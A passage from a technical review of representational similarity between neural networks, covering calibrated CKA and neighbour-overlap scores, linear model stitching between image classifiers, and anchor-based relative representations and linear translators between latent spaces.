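3. Compute the maximum again, and repeat the shuffle several hundred times.
4. Set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.

For a score $s$ with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

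$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, following the method of Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability:

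| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA already removes the effect of width, and Procrustes similarity measures how well the best rotation fits. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The neighbour scores hardly change because their chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which is about 1% for $k=10$ and doesn't depend on width.

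Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, not on a common global layout, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. All 204 pairs still had a CKA significantly above chance, so the models share some global structure. The evidence against global convergence is that this shared structure showed little sign of increasing with capability. It is unclear whether a weak trend remains, because the two versions of CKA give different results.

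They also found that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They tested the distances with a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs, and its calibrated score was about zero. This is a fairly weak test, because with such a narrow range almost every pair of inputs counts as unrelated. The raw scores were therefore near 1 for all models, which left little room to detect agreement.

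### Separating relations from distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that the local and global scores being compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why their results differ.

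Separating the two required a global score that ignores distances, so the study compared the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the points with the least total length. For 1,024 inputs it has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. Calibrated tree overlap was significantly above chance for all of the same 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

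That correlation is less surprising than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour (if no distances are tied), so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. You et al. caution that the tree doesn't capture the full global geometry. Their result shows that agreement extends to the links that join neighbourhoods, but it gives little evidence of whether distant inputs are arranged the same way in both models.

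They then made both scores depend on distance. After scaling each model's distances to a common range, they gave each shared link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models. Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance, and a smaller value demands closer agreement. The table shows how much of each calibrated score remained, along with the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10%:

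| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores would fall as $\tau$ shrinks for any pair of models whose distances differ at all, so the decline alone doesn't show that the models diverge. You et al. therefore tested whether larger models still agreed more. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour overlap was 0.91 without distances, 0.74 at $\tau=1$ and 0.29 at $\tau=0.0001$. For tree overlap, the correlations were 0.77, 0.65 and 0.13. The pattern was similar when they used cosine similarity instead of distance, and when they compared videos with text.

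At $\tau=0.0001$, one of the strictest settings, a 0.1% difference in length almost eliminates a link's weight. The figures in the table are roughly what one would expect if shared links typically differed in length by 10% to 20%. Differences that large would rule out an exact rotation, which preserves every distance. A general linear map can change distances, so they wouldn't be evidence against one.

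### Newer models and closer pairs

Researchers also disagree about whether the original trend continues. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement with vision models levels off for recent language models, and that richer captions don't close the gap. It also criticises the earlier tests for using small datasets, where an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough.

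Scale may not be the main cause. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned more closely with vision models than language models 660 times larger did. The encoder was trained on an objective other than next-token prediction.

Comparing an image model with a text model is also a hard case, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* finds much higher agreement between models trained on the same kind of data. For pairs of language models, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong global agreement and weaker local agreement, the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language models. The Aristotelian result may therefore not apply to pairs of language models, where a linear translator would be most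 useful.

### From a score to a translator

All 204 pairs of vision and language models in these tests are more similar than chance would explain, although the models have no weights in common. Networks can therefore develop some of the same structure without sharing weights. This similarity doesn't show that a linear map can translate between the models, but a low CKA is poor evidence that none can. Under the theorem by Roeder and colleagues, the last layers of two language models with identical outputs can differ by any invertible matrix, including one that stretches the space severely. Such a pair could have a CKA close to zero even though a linear map translates exactly between them.

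SVCCA is more relevant here because it restricts canonical correlation analysis to each network's directions of greatest variance, so it tolerates stretching within those directions. In tests by Gröger and colleagues, SVCCA also lost its upward trend after calibration. This suggests that more capable language models don't become more linearly similar to vision models, at least on 1,024 captions and for the one vision family tested. The result doesn't show how well a linear map would work for any given pair.

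Kornblith and colleagues also describe a direct measure of linear compatibility, the share of variance in one network's activations that a linear fit from the other's explains. Unlike CKA, this score is 1 whenever an exact linear map exists in the direction of the fit. As with any fitted map, though, only the score on held-out inputs counts as evidence.

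## Joining two image networks with a trained linear layer

A translator can explain most of the variance in the receiver's activations and still lose the part that the receiver's later layers depend on. Stitching avoids this problem by running those later layers on the translated activations and measuring the joined network's accuracy. Bansal and colleagues trace the method to a 2015 paper by Lenc and Vedaldi, who found that certain early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier. Most later work has also used image classifiers.

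### How to train a stitch

Researchers freeze both networks, cut each at a chosen layer, and train only a linear layer, called the stitch, that connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other, the receiver. They usually train the stitch on the training set for the receiver's task. The penalty is the drop in test accuracy compared with the intact receiver.

In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, an activation is a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. The standard stitch is a 1×1 convolution. It multiplies the channels at every position by the same matrix and adds the same constants:

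$$z_p\;\mapsto\;z_pM+b,$$

where $z_p$ holds the channels at position $p$. This is an affine map, but a very restricted one. An activation with 64 channels on a 32×32 grid contains 65,536 numbers, so an unrestricted matrix between two such activations would have about 4.3 billion entries. $M$ has 4,096.

The stitch also can't move information from one position to another. Shuffling the positions in the sender's grid wouldn't change CKA, because a shuffle is a rotation of the whole activation, but a 1×1 convolution couldn't undo the shuffle. In vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each, the stitch applies the same linear map to each patch's vector.

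Bansal and colleagues also placed batch normalization on both sides of the convolution to make training easier. After training, one can merge the stitch into a neighbouring layer, so the joined network has the same architecture as the two originals.

### Different seeds, data and training methods

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, using several architectures, including residual networks (ResNets) of different widths and depths and a vision transformer. Wherever they cut a pair, the joined network's error was at most about 3 percentage points higher than an original network's. They call this property stitching connectivity and conjecture that it holds for almost any two networks trained by the same procedure on the same kind of data. Moving the cut up one layer at a time gives a series of working networks that starts with one original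 and ends with the other. The result was similar when the two training sets had no images in common.

Stitching also worked between networks trained by different methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Bansal and colleagues stitched an ordinary classifier to networks that had learned their features without labels, by three self-supervised methods. The penalty was at most about 5 points. They also trained senders on poor labels, such as labels that only distinguished animals from objects, or labels half of which were random. The first half of these senders' layers worked as well in a standard network as its own layers did, except when the sender's labels were entirely random.

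When Bansal and colleagues joined the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images to the upper layers of one trained on 10,000, the result was more accurate than the original 10,000-image network. Lower layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but not the other way around.

However, success at the earliest layers is weak evidence, and results from the middle and late layers are more informative. An untrained sender also had a low penalty at the earliest layers, so those layers may do little that random weights can't do.

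### Working stitches with low CKA

In several of these comparisons CKA was low although the stitch worked:

| Difference between the networks | Error after stitching | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Up to 3 points higher | Varies, as low as 0 |
| Labels or self-supervision (CIFAR-10) | Up to 3 points higher | 0.35 to 0.9 |
| Sender trained on more images | Lower | As low as 0 |
| Wider sender | Lower | 0.7 to 0.9 |

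(The CKA for training-set size compares networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images.)

Bansal and colleagues point out that CKA also measures differences that the receiving network does not use, such as added coordinates of random noise, which a stitching layer can discard.

### Matching activations or training on the task

There are two common ways to fit a stitch. Direct matching uses least squares to map the sender's activations to the receiver's, without using the receiver's upper layers. Task-loss matching sends each training image through the whole joined network and adjusts the stitch to reduce the error at the output.

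Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared direct matching with task-loss training. They began task-loss training from the least-squares solution and trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's output probabilities. Training on the true labels instead gave very similar results. In ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, task-loss training kept nearly all the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at several others. In the later layers, a Procrustes fit, which restricts the linear map, did as well as unrestricted least squares.

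They also used a larger network, Inception V1, on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes. One receiver got a sender trained on CelebA, and another got a sender trained on ImageNet. The table gives the lowest result over nine layers, as a percentage of the receiver's accuracy:

| Sender | Method | Lowest relative accuracy | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
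| CelebA | Direct matching | 98.7% | 90% |
| CelebA | Task loss | 99.8% | 99% |
| ImageNet | Direct matching | 93.5% | 47% |
| ImageNet | Task loss | 97.0% | 76% |

The last column matters because, for most of the attributes, one answer is much more common than the other. Always guessing the more common answer already gives 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy, so a relative accuracy of 93.5% is only about halfway between guessing and the intact receiver. Between networks trained on the same data, though, even direct matching kept at least 90% of the gain over guessing.

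Direct matching does worse than training on the task loss because least squares favors high-variance directions, whether or not the receiving network uses them. When Csiszárik and colleagues started from the least-squares solution and trained the layer further on the task loss, the joined network improved, but the layer explained less of the variance in the target activations. Task-loss training had a clear advantage when they limited the layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. The directions with the most variance were not the ones that mattered most for the task.

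### Many stitches work equally well

A working stitch isn't unique, because some changes to the receiver's activations don't affect its output. In the earlier example of a ten-class classifier whose last activation has 512 coordinates, changes along most directions have no effect. If $W$ holds the receiver's final weights, replacing a stitch $M$ with $M+N$ leaves the output unchanged whenever $NW=0$. At least 98% of the stitch's 262,144 degrees of freedom therefore don't affect the output.

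Csiszárik and colleagues showed that activations in a middle layer can also change without hurting accuracy. They stitched a trained network to itself, starting with the identity map, and trained the stitch to keep accuracy high while making the CKA between the original and stitched activations as low as possible. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. By comparison, task-matched activations from separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92 with the receiver's own.

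They also trained stitches for the same pair of networks from different random starts and averaged the resulting matrices. The averages worked well at most layers but not at the first three, even though the separate stitches had been accurate. At those layers, the training runs don't all approach a single correct matrix. A good stitch shows that a usable translation exists, but we can't tell from its entries which sender feature corresponds to which receiver feature.

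### Allowing only reordering and rescaling

Reordering ReLU units and multiplying each by a positive number are weight symmetries. To test whether two networks differ only by these symmetries, researchers can restrict the stitch to the same operations. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved that if the networks do, such a stitch joins them with no loss in performance.

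Researchers trained 32 pairs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each about 91% accurate, and searched for the best restricted stitch for each pair. These stitches reduced accuracy by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. An unrestricted affine stitch caused almost no loss of accuracy.

The restricted stitch did surprisingly well given that it can't mix channels. For a layer with $n$ channels, it has one ordering and $n$ scaling factors. A rank-one stitch, which reduces the activation to a single direction, has $2n-1$ continuous parameters but lost much more accuracy, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the result. Many units in one network seem to have a rough counterpart in the other. The gap between the restricted and affine stitches suggests that the counterparts aren't exact, though part of it may come from the difficulty of finding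 the best ordering.

### Networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that a stitch can work perfectly between networks that have learned to use different features. They made several training sets from handwritten digits and coloured backgrounds. In one, the label depended on the digit and the background colour was random. In another, the label depended on the colour and there was no digit.

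They then joined each sender to a receiver that had learned to use only the digit. They trained and tested the linear layer between them on images where colour and digit always agreed. At every layer, the joined networks were more accurate than the intact receiver, even when the sender had learned only colours.

Smith and colleagues trained and tested a stitch on plain patches of colour, with no digits, to check that the colour network wasn't still passing on information about the digit's shape. The receiver had learned from greyscale digits and scored 99% on them. With the colour network as sender, the joined network scored 100% on the patches at every layer.

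They also replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per class. They generated 6,000 noisy copies of each and stitched these to the digit receiver with full success.

Clusters explain these results. Suppose the sender's activations form $K$ tight clusters with centres $m_1,\dots,m_K$. If the centres are linearly independent, then for any targets $t_1,\dots,t_K$ there is a matrix with

$$m_iM=t_i\quad\text{for every }i.$$

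The stitch can therefore send each cluster to any point that the receiver assigns to the desired class. This is the earlier problem of having fewer anchors than dimensions. Even 60,000 training images constrain the matrix little more than ten anchors would if the images form ten tight clusters. Smith and colleagues added more noise around the random centres and accuracy fell, which confirmed that the clusters mattered.

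In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself but shifted every label by one, so the joined network had to classify a 7 as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers.

The results for larger networks depend more on the layer. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks stitched before each of five blocks and before the final classifier:

| Sender → receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
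|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15% | 19% | 25% | 46% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| Noise clusters → ImageNet | 5% | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58% | 59% | 62% | 65% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 11% | 11% | 18% | 30% | 45% | 49% | 76% |

The birdsong network classified spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicts the class, so networks have to rely on shape. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, or on ordinary ImageNet for the Stylized ImageNet receiver.

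In the birdsong experiment, the joined network had to sort photographs into ten classes using layers trained on sound. It did little better than the 10% expected by chance when the cut was early, but it beat the baseline when the cut was late enough that the sender had already done most of the sorting. The sender in the last row, the Stylized network, scores only 56% on its own images. A stitch from that sender can't be expected to reach 76%, so its failure to do so is only weak evidence that the two networks are incompatible.

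These results weaken the evidence from late layers most, because any two accurate classifiers will have well-separated clusters there. Successful stitches at early layers are stronger evidence, since the birdsong stitch failed at layers where Bansal and colleagues could join ImageNet networks with little loss of accuracy. But an early stitch can still succeed because of a cue as simple as background colour.

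### Distant layers and different architectures

A stitch can also connect layers with quite different functions. In *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022), late layers of small ResNets worked well when joined to much earlier layers of a receiving network. Balogh and Jelasity examined why in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2025). They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched between all pairs of layers, including layers of the same network.

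A stitch trained on the task loss kept all the accuracy when it connected the output of a ResNet's eighth and last block to its second block. Feeding the first block's output directly into the final classifier kept only 40%. The eighth block has nearly finished classifying the image, so the stitch only needs to encode the answer in a form that the remaining layers will preserve.

Balogh and Jelasity then checked how often each method gave its highest score to the correct layer. The correct layer is the layer itself when comparing layers within one network, and the layer at the same depth when comparing two networks.

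| Method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Different ResNets | Different transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitch | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct stitch, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct stitch, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Chance | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

This test is somewhat harsh on task-loss matching. Many pairs of ResNet layers had relative accuracies between 0.98 and 1, so tiny differences could decide which layer ranked first. The identification rates were low because many other layers also stitched successfully, not because the corresponding layers failed to.

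The activations produced by these stitches were often unlike any the receiver normally computes. Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to separate its normal activations from unusual ones. For the stitch from the eighth block to the second, the detector separated them perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Direct matching, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when the detector classified its activations as normal.

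Networks with different architectures can also be joined. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, and got ImageNet accuracy close to that of the original networks. He also joined very low layers to very high ones. But his method resizes the feature grid and uses nonlinear translators, so the results don't show that a linear map is enough for such distant pairs.

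### Different images with the same activation

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a test designed to detect networks that use different information. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until they have an image $x'$ with nearly the same activation in the sender's lower layers $f$:

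$$\frac{\|f(x')-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}\leq\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They train the stitch on these synthetic images and use the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target. Then they test it on ordinary images.

Suppose the sender encodes only background colour and $x$ is a zero on a red background. The synthetic image $x'$ must also have a red background but need not contain a zero. If the receiver uses the digit, its response to $x'$ will be unrelated to its response to $x$, so the stitch is trained on the wrong targets and fails on ordinary images. If both networks ignore the same differences, the receiver responds to $x'$ much as it does to $x$, and the stitch still works.

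Athanasiadis and colleagues used one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the receiver and four kinds of sender: the receiver itself, a network with a different random start, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images where added coloured pixels revealed the class. This last sender learned so little about the objects that it scored only slightly above chance on unmodified images. They measured how closely the joined network's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's and averaged the results over three random starts.

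With ordinary training, all four senders had high agreement at deep layers, including the one that used coloured pixels. Under the new test, that sender's agreement quickly fell to chance, while the others' agreement declined more gradually, in the order listed. The pattern also held for other architectures and for a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The synthetic images are a possible weakness, since neither network trained on anything like them. As a check, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained stitches on the same images but with the true labels as targets, and these stitches worked on ordinary photographs. The synthetic images therefore preserve the sender's information about the class, and the failures come from the receiver's responses to them. Even so, a stitch between two networks might work on every natural photograph and fail only on strange images, so this test is stricter than testing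 a stitch on held-out photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to check their results against.

### Which controls answer the objection

Bansal and colleagues' use of an untrained sender doesn't address the objection by Smith and colleagues, because a sender trained on the wrong cue, unlike an untrained one, has already separated the classes. Testing on held-out images doesn't address it either if the same cue predicts the class in both the training and test sets.

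Direct matching prevents the abnormal activations that Balogh and Jelasity found between distant layers, but high agreement after matching doesn't show that two networks use the same information. In the experiments by Athanasiadis and colleagues, agreement was high at deep layers even for the sender that used coloured pixels. If both networks have tight clusters for the same classes, least squares can match the clusters no matter what information produced them.

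Breaking the link between cue and class works better when researchers know the cue. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained stitches on images with added pixel patterns that neither network had seen, and reassigned the patterns to different classes in the test images. Agreement with the receiver dropped, which showed that the stitch itself had learned to use the patterns. Training on the synthetic images greatly reduced this effect and doesn't require identifying the cue beforehand.

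Differences within a class would be a useful check on whether a linear map recovers the receiver's activations. A map that only sends each class's cluster to the right place can't predict how the receiver's activations differ between two photographs of cats. A map that predicts those differences on held-out images must carry more information than the class label.

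## Translating with a small set of shared examples

Training a stitch can take tens of thousands of labelled images. Other methods need only a few hundred shared examples, called anchors, and no labels. *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes each input by its similarity to the anchors instead of by its raw coordinates, so it doesn't need to fit a map.

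### Describing an input by its similarity to anchors

Choose anchors $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and let $e(x)$ be a network's activation for the input $x$. The relative representation of $x$ is the list

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(e(x),e(a_k))\big),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Each network computes the list from its own activations. Two networks of different widths still produce lists of the same length, and each position corresponds to the same anchor in both. A decoder (any later part, such as a classifier) can therefore be trained on one network's lists and then used on another's.

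Suppose a network with two-dimensional activations puts the anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and an input at $(0.6,0.8)$. The input's list of cosine similarities to the anchors is $(0.6,0.8)$. If a second network's space is the first one rotated by 90 degrees, its anchors are at $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the input is at $(-0.8,0.6)$, but the list is still $(0.6,0.8)$. The list stays the same under any rotation or reflection, and when every activation is multiplied by the same positive number, because none of these changes the angles between activations.

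A third network stretches the first axis by 2. The anchors move to $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the input to $(1.2,0.8)$, which has length 1.44. The list becomes

$$\left(\frac{1.2}{1.44},\;\frac{0.8}{1.44}\right)\approx(0.83,\;0.55).$$

A classifier that had learned from the first network to pick the class of the more similar anchor would now pick the wrong one. Adding a constant vector to every activation also changes the angles between them. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalization layers in most networks to keep the activations centred.

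### Joining networks with different seeds, languages and designs

Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, with 500 anchors and activations of width 500. When the decoders read similarity lists, the average reconstruction error over four image datasets was 2.8 with the decoder's own encoder and 8.2 with another autoencoder's. When the decoders read raw activations, using another autoencoder's encoder raised the error to about 100. The method was less reliable on CIFAR-100, where the error rose from 3.5 to 18 and varied widely between seeds.

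They also trained a classifier to tell good from bad product reviews, using an English version of the language model RoBERTa as the encoder. Then they gave it reviews in other languages, encoded by language-specific versions of the same design. The anchors were either reviews that they had machine-translated or 768 matching sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100:

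| Encoder's language | Raw activations | Lists, translated reviews | Lists, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Raw activations from another model were about as useful as guessing. The similarity lists restored most of the accuracy for Spanish and French but much less for Japanese. Sentences from an encyclopedia worked as anchors for product reviews, so the anchors don't have to come from the task's own data.

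Moschella and colleagues repeated the test with a single multilingual model, predicting ratings of one to five stars. Using the model's raw activations, the English classifier scored 65 on English and 60 on Spanish. Transferring a classifier between the separate English and Spanish models gave 23 with raw activations and 52 with similarity lists. The multilingual model already represents both languages in the same coordinates, so no translation is necessary, and using similarity lists lowered its Spanish score from 60 to 53.

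Lists also transferred between models with different designs or training methods. Among four English text models, classifiers that sorted questions by type scored an average of 88 with lists from their own encoder, 76 with lists from another model and 21 with another model's raw activations. On a dataset of encyclopedia entries, the corresponding scores were 97, 80 and 7, although the 80 had a standard deviation of 21 points.

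### What the anchors supply

In this literature, "zero-shot" means that the joined network gets no further training. The two networks still share information through the anchors, which pair activations in one network with activations in the other, and the method fails without this pairing. In the example, listing the second network's anchors in the wrong order would turn $(0.6,0.8)$ into $(0.8,0.6)$.

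Pairing examples takes almost no work when both networks accept the same inputs, because one can run the same photographs through both. When the networks handle different languages, someone has to translate the examples. Moschella and colleagues found only 3,338 Wikipedia sentences with a version in all four languages, and drew their 768 anchors from these. The decoder also needs training on similarity lists at least once, so an existing classifier can't use them without retraining.

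### Computing the map directly

Maiorca and colleagues remove that last requirement by using the anchors to fit a map into the receiver's own coordinates, with least squares or Procrustes. Lähner and Moeller independently propose the same approach in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*. In the stretched example, the anchors' activations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the sender and $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the receiver. Least squares returns the matrix that doubles the first coordinate, which maps $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(1.2,0.8)$. Procrustes returns the best rotation, which here is the identity, so the point stays at $(0.6,0.8)$.

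In his thesis, Maiorca treats the two approaches as complementary. Similarity lists require one computation per network and a decoder that accepts them as input. Direct maps work with the existing decoders but must be fitted separately for each pair of networks, so connecting ten networks in both directions takes 90 maps.

Direct maps are much more accurate. Maiorca and colleagues compared the methods on pretrained image and text encoders, with a simple linear classifier as the receiver and about as many anchors as dimensions. These are the average accuracies on four of their datasets:

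| Dataset | Own encoder | Similarity lists | Rotation | Least squares | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The scores for similarity lists are far below the scores Moschella and colleagues reported, such as 80 out of 100 on DBpedia. The two studies used different classifiers and some different encoders, so the size of the gap probably depends on the set-up.

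### When a rotation is enough

The rotation did about as well as the affine map, so Maiorca and colleagues conclude that these pretrained encoders differ mostly by a rotation. They also replaced each least-squares matrix with a rotation derived from it and found that accuracy usually improved or fell only slightly. This second test is less convincing, because accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on MNIST and from 0.74 to 0.57 on TREC.

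Their "rotation" is also part of a larger map. Before fitting it, they rescale every coordinate in both spaces to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the anchors, and they undo the receiver's rescaling afterwards. The full translator is

$$T(x)=\left(\frac{x-\mu_X}{\sigma_X}\,R\right)\sigma_Y+\mu_Y,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ hold the means and standard deviations of the coordinates, and the divisions and multiplications by $\sigma$ act on each coordinate separately. This map can stretch individual axes, so it would handle the stretched example. When they instead scaled each activation to length 1, the rotation's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.68 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.66 to 0.60 on DBpedia. Stretching along the axes therefore helps somewhat, more for text than for images.

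Autoencoders need more than a rotation. Lähner and Moeller trained small ones on images of digits or clothing and compared a linear map with a rigid map, which combines a rotation with a shift. The table gives the reconstruction error on test images:

| Sender → receiver | Width | Anchors | Receiver's own error | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional (digits) | 30 | 100 | 0.483 | 0.539 | 0.483 |
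| Convolutional → convolutional (digits) | 50 | 100 | 0.476 | 0.551 | 0.500 |
| Convolutional → convolutional (digits) | 100 | 200 | 0.473 | 0.522 | 0.480 |
| Convolutional → fully connected (clothing) | 100 | 200 | 0.058 | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Fully connected → convolutional (clothing) | 100 | 200 | 0.045 | 0.713 | 0.141 |

Between networks of the same design, the linear map added almost no error. Between different designs, its error was about three times the receiver's own, and the rigid map failed. Part of that failure may come from scale, because this rigid map can't enlarge or shrink the space, and two different autoencoders can have activations of different sizes. At width 50, the rigid map's poor results came mostly from one autoencoder that matched none of the others well.

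A shortage of anchors doesn't explain the difference. When Lähner and Moeller fitted both maps on the entire training set, the rigid map's error at width 50 was 0.536 and the linear map's was 0.485. A three-layer nonlinear translator did no better than the linear map at that width, and helped only in very narrow spaces, such as two-dimensional ones.

Maiorca and colleagues found a smaller gap when they translated between autoencoders of width 500 using 1,000 anchors. On digits, the cosine similarity between the translated activations and the receiver's true ones was 0.90 for the rotation, 0.92 for least squares and 0.94 for the affine map. All three maps gave a reconstruction error of 0.02, compared with 0.14 without translation. The rotation may have done nearly as well as the other two maps because Maiorca and colleagues rescaled the coordinates.

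Nelson and colleagues' theory predicts the reverse pattern, but for autoencoders it assumes that the decoder nearly preserves distances, and ordinary decoders may not.

### Similarities that ignore stretching

Another way to handle stretching is to keep the similarity lists and replace the cosine. One candidate is a whitened inner product, which divides out the variance of the activations:

$$s(x,a)=e(x)\,\Sigma^{-1}e(a)^\top,$$

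where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the centred activations. No invertible linear map changes this number. If the coordinates in the first example are uncorrelated with variance 1, the stretched network's variances are 4 and 1, and its list is $(1.2\times 2/4,\;0.8\times 1/1)=(0.6,0.8)$, as in the original. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) combines this idea with anchors that are learned mixtures of examples. Its tests leave one network out while learning the mixtures, but that network still has to encode the same examples. Like CCA, whitening gives directions with almost no variance, including noise, as much weight as the main ones.

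Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, measure distance by how much the network's output changes along the way from an input to an anchor. They place equally spaced points $\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_N$ on the straight line from $e(x)$ to $e(a)$, pass each through the decoder $D$, and add up the steps between the outputs:

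$$d(x,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|D(\gamma_j)-D(\gamma_{j-1})\|.$$

Suppose a second network's activations are a linear transformation of the first's, and its decoder undoes that transformation. Then every point on the line gives the same output in both networks, so the distances agree. In the stretched example, if the first network's decoder outputs the activation unchanged and the second's halves the first coordinate, the input is 0.89 from one anchor and 0.63 from the other in both networks.

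The exact distance would follow the shortest curved path, which is slow to compute. Yu and colleagues compared the straight-line version with the curved paths on 100 images from each of two datasets, and the two ranked distances almost identically. They warn that the straight-line version can be inaccurate where the space bends sharply, far from the training data. The method also needs each network's decoder, while cosine similarity needs only activations.

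### How many anchors are needed

If there are fewer anchors than dimensions, the usual least-squares solution sends every direction outside the anchors' span to zero. A rotation fitted on too few anchors preserves lengths along those directions but maps the directions arbitrarily. Lähner and Moeller used the average activation of each of the ten digit classes as anchors. At width 50, the linear map's error was 0.747, compared with 0.500 for 100 random anchors.

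The results above suggest that at width $d$, about $d$ anchors are enough for a rotation and about $2d$ for an unrestricted linear map. Nonlinear translators need far more. At width 50 with 100 anchors, Lähner and Moeller's nonlinear translators had errors between 0.67 and 0.77, higher than the rigid map's.

Similarity lists also lose information when they are shorter than the activations. Moschella and colleagues tested four image encoders. Only one had more dimensions (1,280) than there were anchors, and it transferred worst in most pairings. With encoders that they didn't retrain, accuracy increased steadily with the number of anchors. The choice of anchors mattered less than their number. For word vectors, random anchors worked about as well as anchors spread evenly through the space, and very frequent words worked somewhat worse as anchors.

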